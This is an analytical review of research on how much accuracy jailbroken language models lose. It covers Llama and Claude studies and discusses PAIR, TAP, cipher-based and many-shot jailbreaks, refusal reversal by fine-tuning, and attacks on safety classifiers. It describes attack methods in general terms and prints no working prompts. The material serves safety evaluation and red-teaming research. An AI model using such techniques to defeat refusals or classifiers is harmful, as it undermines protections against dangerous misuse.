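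Llama 3.1 70B originally answers 93.9% of the GSM8K questions correctly. The attack with the highest tax on the version with the system prompt had a tax of 91%, which leaves an accuracy of about 8.5% (9% of 93.9%). In a hypothetical case where the attack got usable answers to 400 of the 1,000 questions, only 34 of those answers would be correct. Dividing 34 by all 1,000 questions would give an accuracy of 3.4% and a loss of 96%, but part of that loss would come from refusals. The tax excludes refusals by dividing by 400 instead.

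The paper's prose contradicts these formulas. It says that a jailbreak on a mathematics question succeeds when the answer is numerically correct and in the required format, and it describes success on the biology questions similarly. Under that definition, every successful answer would be correct, so JailUtil would always be 100%. The tax on GSM8K would be −6.5% for every attack, and no attack could have had a tax of 91%. The reported results fit only the formula's definition, which counts any usable answer as a success, right or wrong.

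The formula understates the tax when a jailbreak works mainly on easy questions, because BaseUtil covers all the questions while JailUtil covers only those the jailbreak got the model to answer. The possible error is greatest when a jailbreak rarely works. Many-shot prompting, for example, got the 70B model to give usable answers to fewer than 20% of the WMDP questions. The original model scored 79.2% on the full set, but in the extreme case it could have answered every question in that small subset correctly. A jailbroken accuracy of 79.2% on the subset would then appear as no tax, although accuracy had really fallen by 20.8%. Computing BaseUtil over the same answered questions would remove this problem.

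### The spread across attacks

The loss of accuracy depended mostly on the jailbreak. On the 70B model with the system prompt, the counter-prompt restored answers with no loss of accuracy on either WMDP or GSM8K. Fine-tuning and many-shot prompting also preserved most of the model's accuracy on both. PAIR, however, reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 91%, and TAP was also among the most damaging attacks there. Losses covered the same range when Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned the model to refuse, and the attack that directly reversed the refusal again caused little loss. They also found similarly high losses for most attacks across the three Llama sizes, and no clear rise in the loss on harder mathematics.

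The paper's largest reported drop in accuracy is 97% in the abstract of an earlier version, listed at the ICLR 2025 conference, and 92% in the version published at ICML 2025. Both figures are maximums over many combinations of attack, model and test, so neither is a good estimate of how much accuracy a model loses under a typical jailbreak.

The near-zero results also need careful interpretation. Fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers in the subject being tested, so it might repair damage or teach the model something new. Many-shot prompting supplies example questions and answers, which often help a language model even when nothing is blocking it, and the original model answered the WMDP questions without examples. In both cases, the benefit could hide a real loss of accuracy. The counter-prompt provides cleaner evidence because it adds only an instruction. However, it counteracts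 an instruction to refuse that the researchers had put in the prompt, and it would be unlikely to work on a model that had learned to refuse through extensive safety training.

On EvilMath, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals came from Anthropic's own training, the largest tax was 26%. PAIR and TAP got the model to answer more than 99% of the questions. The largest tax was much lower than on GSM8K, but the model, the questions and the source of the refusals all differed, so nobody can tell from these results which difference explains the gap.

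The EvilMath baseline also seems inconsistent with how the problems were selected. Nikolić and colleagues give Claude's accuracy on UnicornMath as 56.5%, so a 26% tax would leave about 42%. But they kept only EvilMath problems whose UnicornMath counterparts the model had solved, so the baseline on those problems should be close to 100%. Perhaps they measured the 56.5% before removing the problems the model had failed. If they used the filtered problems for the jailbroken runs and the unfiltered ones for the baseline, the 26% is too low, because 42% accuracy on problems Claude could otherwise solve would be a loss of about 58%. If both figures come from the same problems, the 26% stands. The figure is therefore better treated as evidence that real safety training does not prevent a tax than as a precise estimate of its size.

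### Does a more successful jailbreak cost more?

The StrongREJECT tests suggested that jailbreaks that are better at getting models to comply also lower the quality of their answers more. Nikolić and colleagues found no such pattern across the attacks they tested. GCG and TAP got usable answers to similar shares of the GSM8K questions, but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. The same was true of fine-tuning and PAIR on WMDP. The main exception was the 405B model on WMDP, where the most successful jailbreaks, including PAIR, also tended to reduce accuracy slightly more.

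The studies may disagree partly because they counted success differently. String matching counts nonsense as success, so attacks that confuse the model rank high on willingness. Nikolić and colleagues require an answer in a set format, which a confused model will often fail to give. Attacks that produce nonsense would then rank low instead, which would weaken or remove a tradeoff like the one in StrongREJECT. The studies also tested different attacks. Several of the 37 in StrongREJECT encode the request or restrict the form of the reply, while two in the later study only reverse the refusal. The later study also tested only eight attacks, so a moderate correlation could go unnoticed.

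Success and cost both matter to an attacker who makes one pass through a set of questions. The share of all questions answered correctly is

JailSucc × JailUtil = JailSucc × BaseUtil × (1 − JTax)

With a success rate below 20% and a tax of zero, many-shot prompting on WMDP would get correct answers to fewer than 16% of the questions, even though the model loses no accuracy when it answers. An attack with a tax of 50% that always got an answer would get about 40% right. How dangerous a jailbreak is therefore depends on both its success rate and its tax.

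### Why PAIR ranks high in one study and low in the other

The most effective attacks in StrongREJECT included PAIR and Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), a group of attacks in which a second model argues the target into complying. Bowen and colleagues report that no other attack averaged more than 0.37 out of 1 against GPT-4o. Souly and colleagues call both PAIR and PAP effective, in contrast to jailbreaks that only get past refusals. Nikolić and colleagues, however, found that a model attacked with PAIR lost most of its ability to do grade-school mathematics.

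StrongREJECT ranks attacks on models that refuse, so an attack gets credit for drawing any answer at all. The jailbreak tax measures only the quality of the answers. If the models refuse most other attacks, PAIR can rank near the top in StrongREJECT and still make answers somewhat worse.

The graders also had different information. StrongREJECT's judge is given the original prompt, but not the rewritten one or a reference answer. It would probably detect if PAIR had turned a request into something unrelated. It is much less likely to detect one wrong quantity, and it is instructed to choose the higher rating when in doubt. Nikolić and colleagues compare each answer with a known number or letter, so a single slip makes the whole answer wrong.

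This matters especially for PAIR because PAIR rewrites the question. Suppose the original asks how much a baker earns by selling 12 of her 16 loaves at $3 each, which is $36. A second model turns this into a dramatic story in which she sells all 16. The target correctly answers $48, and the grader marks it wrong, even though the target hasn't lost any ability and has only solved a different problem. The same rewriting would do much less harm to a request for a bread recipe, because a story about a baker who explains her recipe can still contain a good recipe.

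To keep PAIR from altering the questions, Nikolić and colleagues ran a second version in which the rewriting model, GPT-4o mini, was told to change only the text around the question. They gave TAP the same instruction, and it still caused one of the largest accuracy drops on GSM8K. On the hardest MATH problems, TAP reduced accuracy by more than 40%, compared with more than 80% for PAIR. The gap is consistent with altered questions causing part of PAIR's loss, though TAP also searches differently. The loss under TAP suggests that a distracting context makes the target model reason worse, but GPT-4o mini may not always have followed the instruction. Checking the rewritten questions by hand, or giving them to a model that doesn't refuse, would show how many still had the original answer.

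PAIR may also have an advantage on any benchmark that uses a model as judge. It keeps rewriting its prompt until its own judge model gives the answer a high enough score, which selects for answers that language models rate highly. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested whether their evaluator stays reliable when an attack optimises against such a score. On a mathematics test, a wrong number is marked wrong even if the answer passes a judge that checks for compliance.

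Finally, a jailbreak could greatly weaken a model's careful reasoning and still leave it able to answer StrongREJECT's easy questions. For the first version of the benchmark, Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions "not so complex that model capabilities greatly influence the answer".

The results are therefore compatible. PAIR can get useful answers to open-ended requests that tolerate rewording, and it can ruin tasks whose answers depend on every detail of the question. A harmful technical task may contain both kinds of work, so neither 0.74, the highest average of any single attack on GPT-4o in StrongREJECT, nor the 91% tax on GSM8K is a safe estimate of PAIR's effect on it. Later work has not settled this. Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that the tax shrinks in more capable Claude models, but they used only jailbreaks that, unlike PAIR, need no second model to write them.

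### What a small tax says about safety training

Nikolić and colleagues also infer that the alignment tax must be small, because the best attacks barely reduce accuracy. A large alignment tax would lower accuracy under every attack, since no jailbreak can restore what training has erased.

The reasoning is sound for the added refusals, provided that the attack doesn't teach the model anything. If an attack restores 99% of the original accuracy, at most 1% was lost for good. The system prompt could not have caused any permanent loss, because an instruction leaves the weights unchanged, so the fine-tuning result is more informative. Training a model to refuse a single subject evidently left its knowledge of that subject largely recoverable, although the reversal trained it on the same subject again.

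The conclusion doesn't extend to a developer's full safety training. Any ability that Meta's safety training removed from the Llama models was missing both before and after Nikolić and colleagues added refusal behavior, so the measured tax doesn't include that loss.

In a hypothetical case, a model trained only to be helpful scores 80% on a test, and the developer's safety training lowers its score to 76%. Researchers then make the released model refuse the subject, reverse the refusal and measure 76% again. The jailbreak tax is zero, but the model has still lost 5% of its original accuracy to safety training.

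EvilMath relies on real safety training, but it can't measure whether Anthropic's training made Claude worse at arithmetic in general. Its baseline is the same safety-trained Claude model answering questions about unicorns, so a general loss would lower accuracy on both the harmful and harmless versions. The comparison can detect only a loss that appears when the content looks harmful.

Measuring the developer's alignment tax would require a helpful-only model that differs from the released one only in its safety training. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to unaligned versions of their models, mainly to measure the jailbreak tax on actually harmful tasks in fields where researchers can check the answers reliably, such as cybersecurity.

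## Whether more capable models lose less when jailbroken

Most of the losses described above come from models released in 2024 or earlier. If a jailbreak costs a strong model less accuracy than a weak one, those figures are a poor guide to the models developers worry about most. Two studies tested this and disagreed. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was no smaller for large Llama models than for small ones. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues found that more capable Claude models lost less.

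### Three sizes of Llama

Nikolić and colleagues repeated their Llama 3.1 70B experiment on the 8B and 405B versions to test whether the jailbreak tax was mainly a weakness of small models. Jailbreaks alter the prompt in unusual ways, and a small model may make mistakes after changes in wording that a larger one handles easily. If this explains the tax, it should fall as models grow.

Without a jailbreak, the larger models were more accurate. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 69.5% for the 8B model, 79.2% for the 70B and 82.8% for the 405B. On GSM8K, it was 82.1%, 93.9% and 95.1%. For most attacks, however, the jailbreak tax was about as high in the larger models, and Nikolić and colleagues concluded that greater capability does not reduce it.

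This conclusion rests on only five of the study's eight attacks, because Nikolić and colleagues did not run the other three on the 405B version. Two of the five, the counter-prompt and many-shot prompting, consistently preserved its accuracy, so there was almost no loss for greater capability to reduce. If the loss of accuracy did shrink with capability up to 405B, that trend could therefore have appeared only with MultiJail, PAIR and TAP, which all translate or rewrite the prompt.

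Another reason to expect no trend for PAIR and TAP is that some of the capability loss may come from rewriting that alters the question. A larger target model can't recover information that is missing from its prompt, so this loss would be similar at every model size.

The three models also differed in how often they refused. With the system prompt, the 70B model refused nearly every GSM8K question, while the other two answered more than a fifth of them. PAIR and TAP stop rewriting a prompt once a judge model classifies the target's response as compliant, so a model that refuses less may receive a prompt closer to the original. Differences in refusal could therefore hide some of the effect of size.

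### Twenty-eight attacks on Claude models

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested five of the company's models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line, and Opus is its most capable. In the standard setup, Opus 4.6 scored well below Anthropic's published results, so they also ran it with thinking at maximum effort, which lets the model reason at length before answering.

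Fifteen of the 28 jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Five came from expert testers at the British and American government AI institutes, and eight had already been published. Nineteen disguise the text with some form of cipher, and the other nine use methods such as role-play, injected instructions or strings of characters found by automated search. All 28 apply a fixed transformation to the question, so none needs a second language model to rewrite it.

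The questions came from GPQA Diamond, the biology part of WMDP, the text part of VCT, and ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios from LAB-Bench. Zhu and colleagues presented all of them as multiple choice.

They combined each jailbreak with ten prompting strategies. One simply asks for the answer, while others ask the model to explain its reasoning first, rule out wrong options, or criticise its first attempt. Half of the strategies use a second message to collect the final choice. No strategy was best in more than about 20% of the 840 combinations of model configuration, benchmark and jailbreak. Using any single strategy throughout would have understated the retained accuracy by several percentage points for most jailbreaks.

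The score for jailbreak *j* on benchmark *b* and model *m* is the highest accuracy over the strategies *s*:

Acc(*j*, *b*, *m*) = max over *s* of Acc(*j*, *b*, *m*, *s*)

The baseline, Acc₀(*b*, *m*), is the model's highest accuracy over the same ten strategies without a jailbreak. Relative degradation is then

RelDeg(*j*, *b*, *m*) = 1 − Acc(*j*, *b*, *m*) / Acc₀(*b*, *m*)

Haiku 4.5 answered 64.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly without a jailbreak and an average of 39.1% across the 28 jailbreaks, a mean relative degradation of 39.5% (1 − 39.1/64.6). The accuracy of Opus 4.6 with thinking fell only from 92.4% to 87.3%, a relative degradation of 5.5%.

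The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, followed by mean accuracy with one. The last two rows give the average relative degradation, first over all five benchmarks and then excluding CloningScenarios.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 → 39.1 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
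| WMDP biology | 82.2 → 55.1 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| VCT text | 47.9 → 32.7 | 58.3 → 38.6 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 70.8 → 62.4 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7 → 37.5 | 62.0 → 51.1 | 62.0 → 55.0 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 67.6 → 64.6 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6 → 39.7 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |
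| Mean loss, all five | 33.1% | 24.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% | 11.4% | 7.7% |
| Mean loss, other four | 33.6% | 23.0% | 16.4% | 10.4% | 9.9% | 3.5% |

The mean loss falls with each column to the right in the table. The more capable models lost the same or less under nearly every individual jailbreak, so a few extreme attacks do not explain the trend. Losses from attacks without a cipher dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then mostly stayed in single digits, while losses from complex ciphers fell more gradually. A handful of ciphers still caused substantial losses in every model.

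### How much of the trend comes from capability

Zhu and colleagues highlight a loss of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6, the strongest. The 7.7% comes from a run with maximum thinking, which only Opus 4.6 had. Without thinking, Opus 4.6 lost 11.4%, barely less than the 11.8% for Opus 4.5. The fall from 33.1% to 11.4% is still large, but the further drop to 7.7% comes from the added thinking. Haiku 4.5 might also have lost less with maximum thinking.

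A fixed test also gets easier as models improve. A model that knows an answer well may be more likely to choose correctly after misreading part of a disguised question than a model that barely knows it. The loss could then shrink on these benchmarks while staying just as large on problems near the limit of the stronger model's ability.

Pairs of models with the same baseline give a rough check on this explanation. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored 62.0% on ProtocolQA without a jailbreak, so the test was about equally hard for them. With a jailbreak, they averaged 51.1% and 55.0%. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with thinking both scored 71.9% on the VCT questions, but averaged 63.8% and 67.4% under the jailbreaks. In both pairs, the more capable configuration retained more. A third pair, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without thinking, showed no difference on CloningScenarios, where both scored 75.8% at baseline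 and 62.7% with a jailbreak. These comparisons suggest that easier questions are not the whole explanation, although the differences are small and models with the same baseline may differ in knowledge.

Random guessing distorts the figures in the other direction and makes the weaker models' losses look too small. Guessing would score 25% on WMDP. Subtracting that from both of Haiku 4.5's scores leaves 57.2 points without a jailbreak and 30.1 with one, a loss of 47% instead of 33%. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 with thinking only from 2.3% to 3.2%. The correction increases the difference between the two models' losses, but it is approximate because a reply that contains no choice scores zero.

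An attacker who wants correct answers will care more about the accuracy that remains than about the percentage lost, and the newer models also do better on that measure. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with thinking scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. On GPQA Diamond, it also outscored Opus 4.5 without a jailbreak, by 87.3% to 83.3%. More generally, Zhu and colleagues observe that a jailbroken model tends to score about as well as an ordinary model one or two tiers below it.

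### The exception of CloningScenarios

Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 with thinking comes from CloningScenarios, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a relative loss of 24.5%. The model's relative losses on the other four benchmarks were 5.5%, 2.3%, 6.3% and zero. CloningScenarios accounts for 24.5 of the 38.7 percentage points lost across all five benchmarks, or about 63%. Without it, the mean loss is 3.5%.

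The 7.7% average loss makes the loss look more widespread than it was, since accuracy barely changed on most of the tests. But dropping CloningScenarios from the average would remove the test on which thinking helped most. Thinking raised the score of Opus 4.6 on that test by 21.2 points without a jailbreak, from 75.8% to 97.0%, but raised the mean score by only 10.5 points with one, from 62.7% to 73.2%. The jailbreaks removed about half of the benefit of thinking on these long cloning problems.

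Part of this loss may come from the test setup. Disguising the long CloningScenarios questions often made them much longer, and Zhu and colleagues capped replies at 16,384 tokens. If the cap included the model's thinking, the model may have used much of it in some runs just to read the disguised question. An attacker with a higher limit might lose less capability.

The benchmark also seems very small, since all the reported scores without a jailbreak correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 33. If it has 33 questions, 97.0% is 32 correct answers, and each question changes the score by about three points. If the model had got two fewer right without a jailbreak, its loss on CloningScenarios would have been 19.5% and its overall mean loss 6.7%. Keeping the best of ten scores makes a lucky baseline more likely. It also inflates the jailbroken scores, but those are averaged over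 28 attacks, so one lucky score among them matters less than a lucky baseline, which affects the entire comparison.

Opus 4.6 with thinking scored 66.7% on ProtocolQA both with and without a jailbreak, which may be partly due to chance. Since the jailbroken score is an average across attacks, any attack that lowered accuracy must have been offset by another that appeared to raise it. An average loss too small to detect is more likely than jailbreaks having no effect.

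### Why the two studies may disagree

The two studies tested few of the same attacks. GCG is the clearest overlap, but it can't settle the disagreement because Nikolić and colleagues did not run it on their largest model, and Zhu and colleagues found that it caused almost no loss at any level of capability. The Claude results depend heavily on ciphers, which weaker models often fail to decode, so better decoding alone could produce much of the trend. None of the attacks on Llama used a cipher. The most damaging ones used another model to rewrite the prompt, and any change in meaning would mislead a strong model as much as a weak one.

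The two studies also cover different ranges of ability, with the 2026 models starting about where the 2025 models stop, at least on the WMDP biology questions. Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the 2025 comparison, scored 82.8%, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest in the 2026 comparison, scored 82.2% when simply asked for the answer. The jailbreak tax might stay level up to roughly that point and fall beyond it, which would also fit the sharp drop between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 for attacks without a cipher. This match is only suggestive, though, because two models with the same biology knowledge can differ greatly in how well they handle a complicated prompt.

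"More capable" also meant something different in each study. The three Llama models belong to the same generation and differ mainly in size. The Claude models come from several releases and product lines, and Anthropic may have changed their data and training methods as well as their size. Better training could make a model more resistant to confusing prompts even if adding parameters alone does not.

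The jailbreak tax also leaves out missing answers, while relative degradation counts them as wrong. Suppose a weak model normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Under a jailbreak, it gives a usable answer to only 60 and gets 48 right. It is right on 80% of those 60, so its jailbreak tax is zero, but its relative degradation is 1 − 48/80, or 40%. A strong model that answers every question and gets 90 right both with and without the jailbreak would show no loss on either measure. Across these two models, relative degradation would fall as capability rose, while the tax stayed at zero.

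It is unclear how often this happened with the Claude models, because the published accuracies don't separate wrong answers from missing ones. Multiple-choice questions probably limited the effect, since a model can pick a letter even when its reasoning is confused. Missing answers also explain little of the high jailbreak taxes on Llama, which remain after excluding unanswered questions.

Choosing the best of ten strategies may have helped the stronger models more. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the best strategy was most often a plain request for an answer. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with thinking, it was most often a two-message strategy that told the model to restore the question to plain language before solving it. Weaker models seemed unable to benefit from such instructions. Nikolić and colleagues did not try a comparable set of strategies for each attack, so they may have underestimated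 what the 405B model could do when jailbroken. The 2026 study better represents an attacker who has time to experiment.

Different attacks seem the most likely main reason the studies disagree, because they would affect the trend even if both studies had used the same models and scoring. If so, the two results are compatible, because capability helps a model cope with a disguised question but not with one that has lost information. A direct test would run both sets of attacks on both model families and check that each rewritten question still has its original answer. Until then, the Claude trend is best read as applying to attacks that leave the question recoverable, and the Llama result is weak evidence that losses stay constant in general.

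### How far the Claude result extends

Zhu and colleagues tested one family of models, made by their employer, Anthropic. They expect the trend to hold for other families and call for replications, but nobody appears to have published one yet. There is no obvious motive to exaggerate the result, since it weakens a reason to feel reassured about Anthropic's models. Outsiders would still struggle to reproduce it exactly, because the paper withholds the full jailbreaks to prevent misuse.

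The questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests, so this test would miss any loss that occurs when the subject triggers a model's safety training. The model might then reason worse or give a deliberately vague answer. The format may also have made the task easier than a real attack. In the two-message strategies, the answer options arrive in plain text even when a cipher hides the question. A model that decoded only part of the question could use the options to work out the rest, but a request for open-ended instructions would not include any options. In a preliminary test on multi-step tasks, the losses were much larger.

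The average also includes many attacks that would fail in practice. Anthropic protects its stronger models with classifiers, separate programs that inspect conversations and block harmful ones. When Zhu and colleagues tried the jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology prompts, the current classifier stopped most of the jailbreaks nearly every time. An attacker has to use whatever gets through, and the loss under that attack may be far above or below the mean of all 28. Anthropic had earlier reported that some attacks on its filters cut accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74% to as low as 32%, but Opus 4.6 with thinking lost only about 2% of its accuracy under one automated attack on deployed filters.

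Evidence from other model families is indirect. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) tested models on logic questions that had been obfuscated to make them harder to follow. The test did not involve refusals, but the task resembles the extra work that some jailbreaks impose. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 45.66% of their accuracy, compared with 42.77% for four models that the paper classes as smaller, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On number-series questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 87% even though it is a reasoning model.

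Greater capability didn't protect against this kind of obfuscation. However, the comparison is a weak test of the Claude trend because the two groups are not cleanly ordered by ability. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is more than a year newer. Obfuscating a problem's logic may also make the problem itself harder, whereas decoding a cipher recovers the original question.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers jailbreak tests, run under common conditions, of the more recent models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It ranks them by the estimated cost of finding a reliable attack, but does not report how much accuracy they lose. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two least secure models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Applying these jailbreaks to harmless questions with known answers would show whether current models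 outside the Claude family also retain most of their accuracy.

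## Why some prompt attacks make answers worse

Rewriting that changes the question can explain only some of the accuracy lost to jailbreak prompts, because the attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested on Claude lowered accuracy without such rewriting.

A prompt attack may make answers worse because the model can't decode a disguised question, because it decodes the question but reasons badly when it has to work in code, or because the text around the question interferes with answering it. These explanations lead to different expectations about future models. For example, better decoding would remove the first problem but would not help a model that loses track of a problem in a crowded prompt.

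### Failing to decode the question

Nineteen of the 28 attacks on Claude use encoding. To check whether the models could read the encoded questions, Zhu and colleagues audited transcripts of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 answering GPQA Diamond. Decoding success had a correlation of 0.793 with what they call task precision, so it statistically accounts for about 63% of the variation in precision (0.793² ≈ 0.63). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

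The correlation probably overstates the effect of decoding. Opus 4.5 is better than Haiku 4.5 at both decoding and science, so a comparison across the three models would show some correlation even if decoding did not affect the answers. Calculating the correlation separately for each model would remove this problem, but Zhu and colleagues report only one figure for all three.

Zhu and colleagues also ranked the attacks on each model from least to most damaging. The loss stays low for much of the ranking and then climbs steeply. They interpret the bend as the point where the model can no longer decode the text. The curve fits a nearly all-or-nothing failure, but ranking any set of losses that contains a few large ones would produce a similar curve.

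The WMDP biology scores are stronger evidence that some of the loss occurs before reasoning starts. Without a jailbreak, Haiku 4.5 did no better on these questions when asked to reason than when asked only for the answer, so poorer reasoning is unlikely to explain the 27 points it lost under the jailbreaks. Failed decoding can explain the loss, although part of it may come from replies that contained no readable choice.

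Researchers could test this explanation directly by adapting an experiment on foreign languages. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that do worse on questions in languages such as Swahili. These models usually reason in English, whatever the language of the question. Kang and colleagues inserted a correct English translation of the question at the start of the model's reasoning and measured how much its accuracy recovered. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three levels of mathematics problems.

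| Difficulty | English question | Swahili question | Swahili question, translation inserted | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96.5% | 29.3% | 88.0% | 87% |
| Medium | 74.7% | 45.6% | 67.5% | 75% |
| High | 53.9% | 28.8% | 50.4% | 86% |

Most of the gap came from misreading the question, even on the hardest problems. This study used Swahili rather than a cipher and did not involve jailbreaks, but the same method would work for an encoded harmless question. Any accuracy the model regained when the plain text was inserted would have been lost in decoding, and any remaining loss would need another explanation.

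### Reasoning in code

According to Zhu and colleagues, *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025) found that models struggle to reason when they write their chain of thought in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that the loss comes from reasoning in the cipher, not from failing to understand it.

The audit and the study by Guo, Sleight and Roger put different demands on the model, which is why their results seem to conflict. In the audit, decoding success was closely tied to accuracy. A Claude model that receives an encoded question can often write it out in plain language first and reason from there, so its main difficulty is reading the question. Guo, Sleight and Roger looked at models that had to reason in cipher, and being able to read the cipher was not enough for that.

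Some jailbreaks require the model to write in an unfamiliar form. Eight of the 28 attacks on Claude disguise the output, and most of these also encode the question. However, Zhu and colleagues name three attacks that remained difficult for every model, and they list only one as disguising the output. An attack can evidently cause a large loss of capability without requiring the model to write in an unfamiliar form.

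Experiments with human languages can change the form of a model's reasoning while keeping the question the same. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) told six open models to reason in a specified language. The models often slipped back into English or Chinese, so the researchers repeated the test, this time starting the models' reasoning with a sentence in the required language. The models then followed the instruction far more often, but their accuracy usually fell.

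Skywork-OR1 32B was the most accurate of the six models. Its accuracy, averaged over 11 languages, fell from 44.8% to 29.6% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 53.6% to 39.8% on GPQA. It fell only from 75.4% to 71.9% on MGSM, which has much easier grade-school problems, and another 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.5 points on MGSM. Each model got the same questions in both conditions, so a failure to understand them is unlikely to explain the drop.

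Reasoning in English can also make answers worse, because the model may mistranslate the question. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025), a second model attributed 77% of a reasoning model's wrong answers on MGSM to translation errors when it reasoned in English about questions in languages with little training data, compared with 30% for languages with plenty. These percentages depend on the second model's judgment. A jailbroken model that decodes a question into English before solving it could make the same kind of error.

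How much an unfamiliar form worsens answers also depends on training. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had extra pretraining on Japanese text and trained it to reason in Japanese. The model then used Japanese in all its reasoning and stayed competitive with English-reasoning versions on most English benchmarks, though it did worse on several Japanese ones. Much the same training failed on a model without the extra pretraining, and after 15,000 steps only 6 of 192 reasoning traces contained any Japanese. An obscure cipher is probably closer to the second case, because a model will have seen very little text in it, and someone who can only write prompts can't give the model more pretraining.

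### Added text

Nine of the attacks on Claude use no cipher, so decoding can't explain the losses they cause. Zhu and colleagues looked for a property that would predict the loss from attacks both with and without ciphers. They subtracted the plain question's token count from the jailbroken version's and compared the difference with the relative degradation.

Attacks that added more tokens tended to make answers worse, with a rank correlation of 0.69 over all five benchmarks. The correlation was 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, 0.78 on both WMDP biology and the VCT questions, 0.69 on ProtocolQA and 0.41 on CloningScenarios. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low correlation on CloningScenarios to its long questions, which become very long when encoded. The median attack added nearly 16,000 tokens on that benchmark, compared with about 2,200 on GPQA Diamond, so most attacks may already have been long enough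 that adding more tokens did little further harm.

The correlation also held within each type of attack, at 0.59 for ciphers and 0.72 for the rest. The second figure suggests that added text makes answers worse even when the model has nothing to decode, but it comes from only nine attacks. Losses from those attacks also mostly stayed in single digits for every model except Haiku 4.5, the weakest, so the 0.72 correlation may largely reflect that one model.

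Zhu and colleagues also tested whether unusual text causes the degradation. They measured each jailbroken prompt's *perplexity*, or how hard the text was for Sonnet 4.5 to predict. Perplexity had a correlation of −0.25 with degradation, and 0.13 after controlling for the number of added tokens, but neither was clearly different from zero. They conclude that the burden of decoding comes from the amount of text rather than how unusual it is.

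That conclusion goes somewhat further than the measurement supports. Some of the longest prompts consist of repetitive symbols, which are easy to predict one at a time even if the model has rarely seen the encoding as a whole, so these prompts would have ordinary perplexity. The analysis therefore doesn't rule out that answers get worse because models reason badly in forms they have rarely practised. With 28 attacks, it could also miss a moderate effect.

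The number of added tokens is also an imperfect measure. Zhu and colleagues use it as a stand-in for complexity, because a longer prompt may have a harder encoding, more layers of disguise or more instructions to follow. To test whether length itself makes answers worse, a researcher has to lengthen a prompt without making it more complicated.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about them. They checked separately whether the model could still recite the problem word for word. With MMLU questions padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 out of 1,000, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank space, and even when they blocked the model from attending to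 the padding, which left only the extra distance between the facts and the question.

Larger models were less sensitive to added length. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MMLU. The median jailbreak on GPQA Diamond added less than a tenth as much text. In *QMFOL* (2026), a study of logic problems, 600 tokens of neutral padding lowered the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-32B only from 76.74% to 75.69%. Length alone therefore probably explains little of the loss in the stronger Claude models, except perhaps on the very long CloningScenarios prompts.

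The content of the added text seems to matter more. The same Qwen model did worse when the extra material was logical rules resembling the relevant ones. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) similarly found that models reasoned for longer and answered less accurately as irrelevant passages became more similar to the question. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), added content hurt performance most when it competed with the task, but some of the largest drops came from making the steps of a problem hard to follow. A jailbreak that breaks up a question and scatters the pieces through other text makes the question hard to follow in a similar way.

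Distraction doesn't affect every model, however. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open models short deductions surrounded by irrelevant rules. Most remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and several still answered every problem correctly with 128. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, fell to 65% accuracy with 64 rules. Reasoning ability doesn't reliably protect a model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 economics tasks with and without a misleading passage, and models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as those with no reasoning mode.

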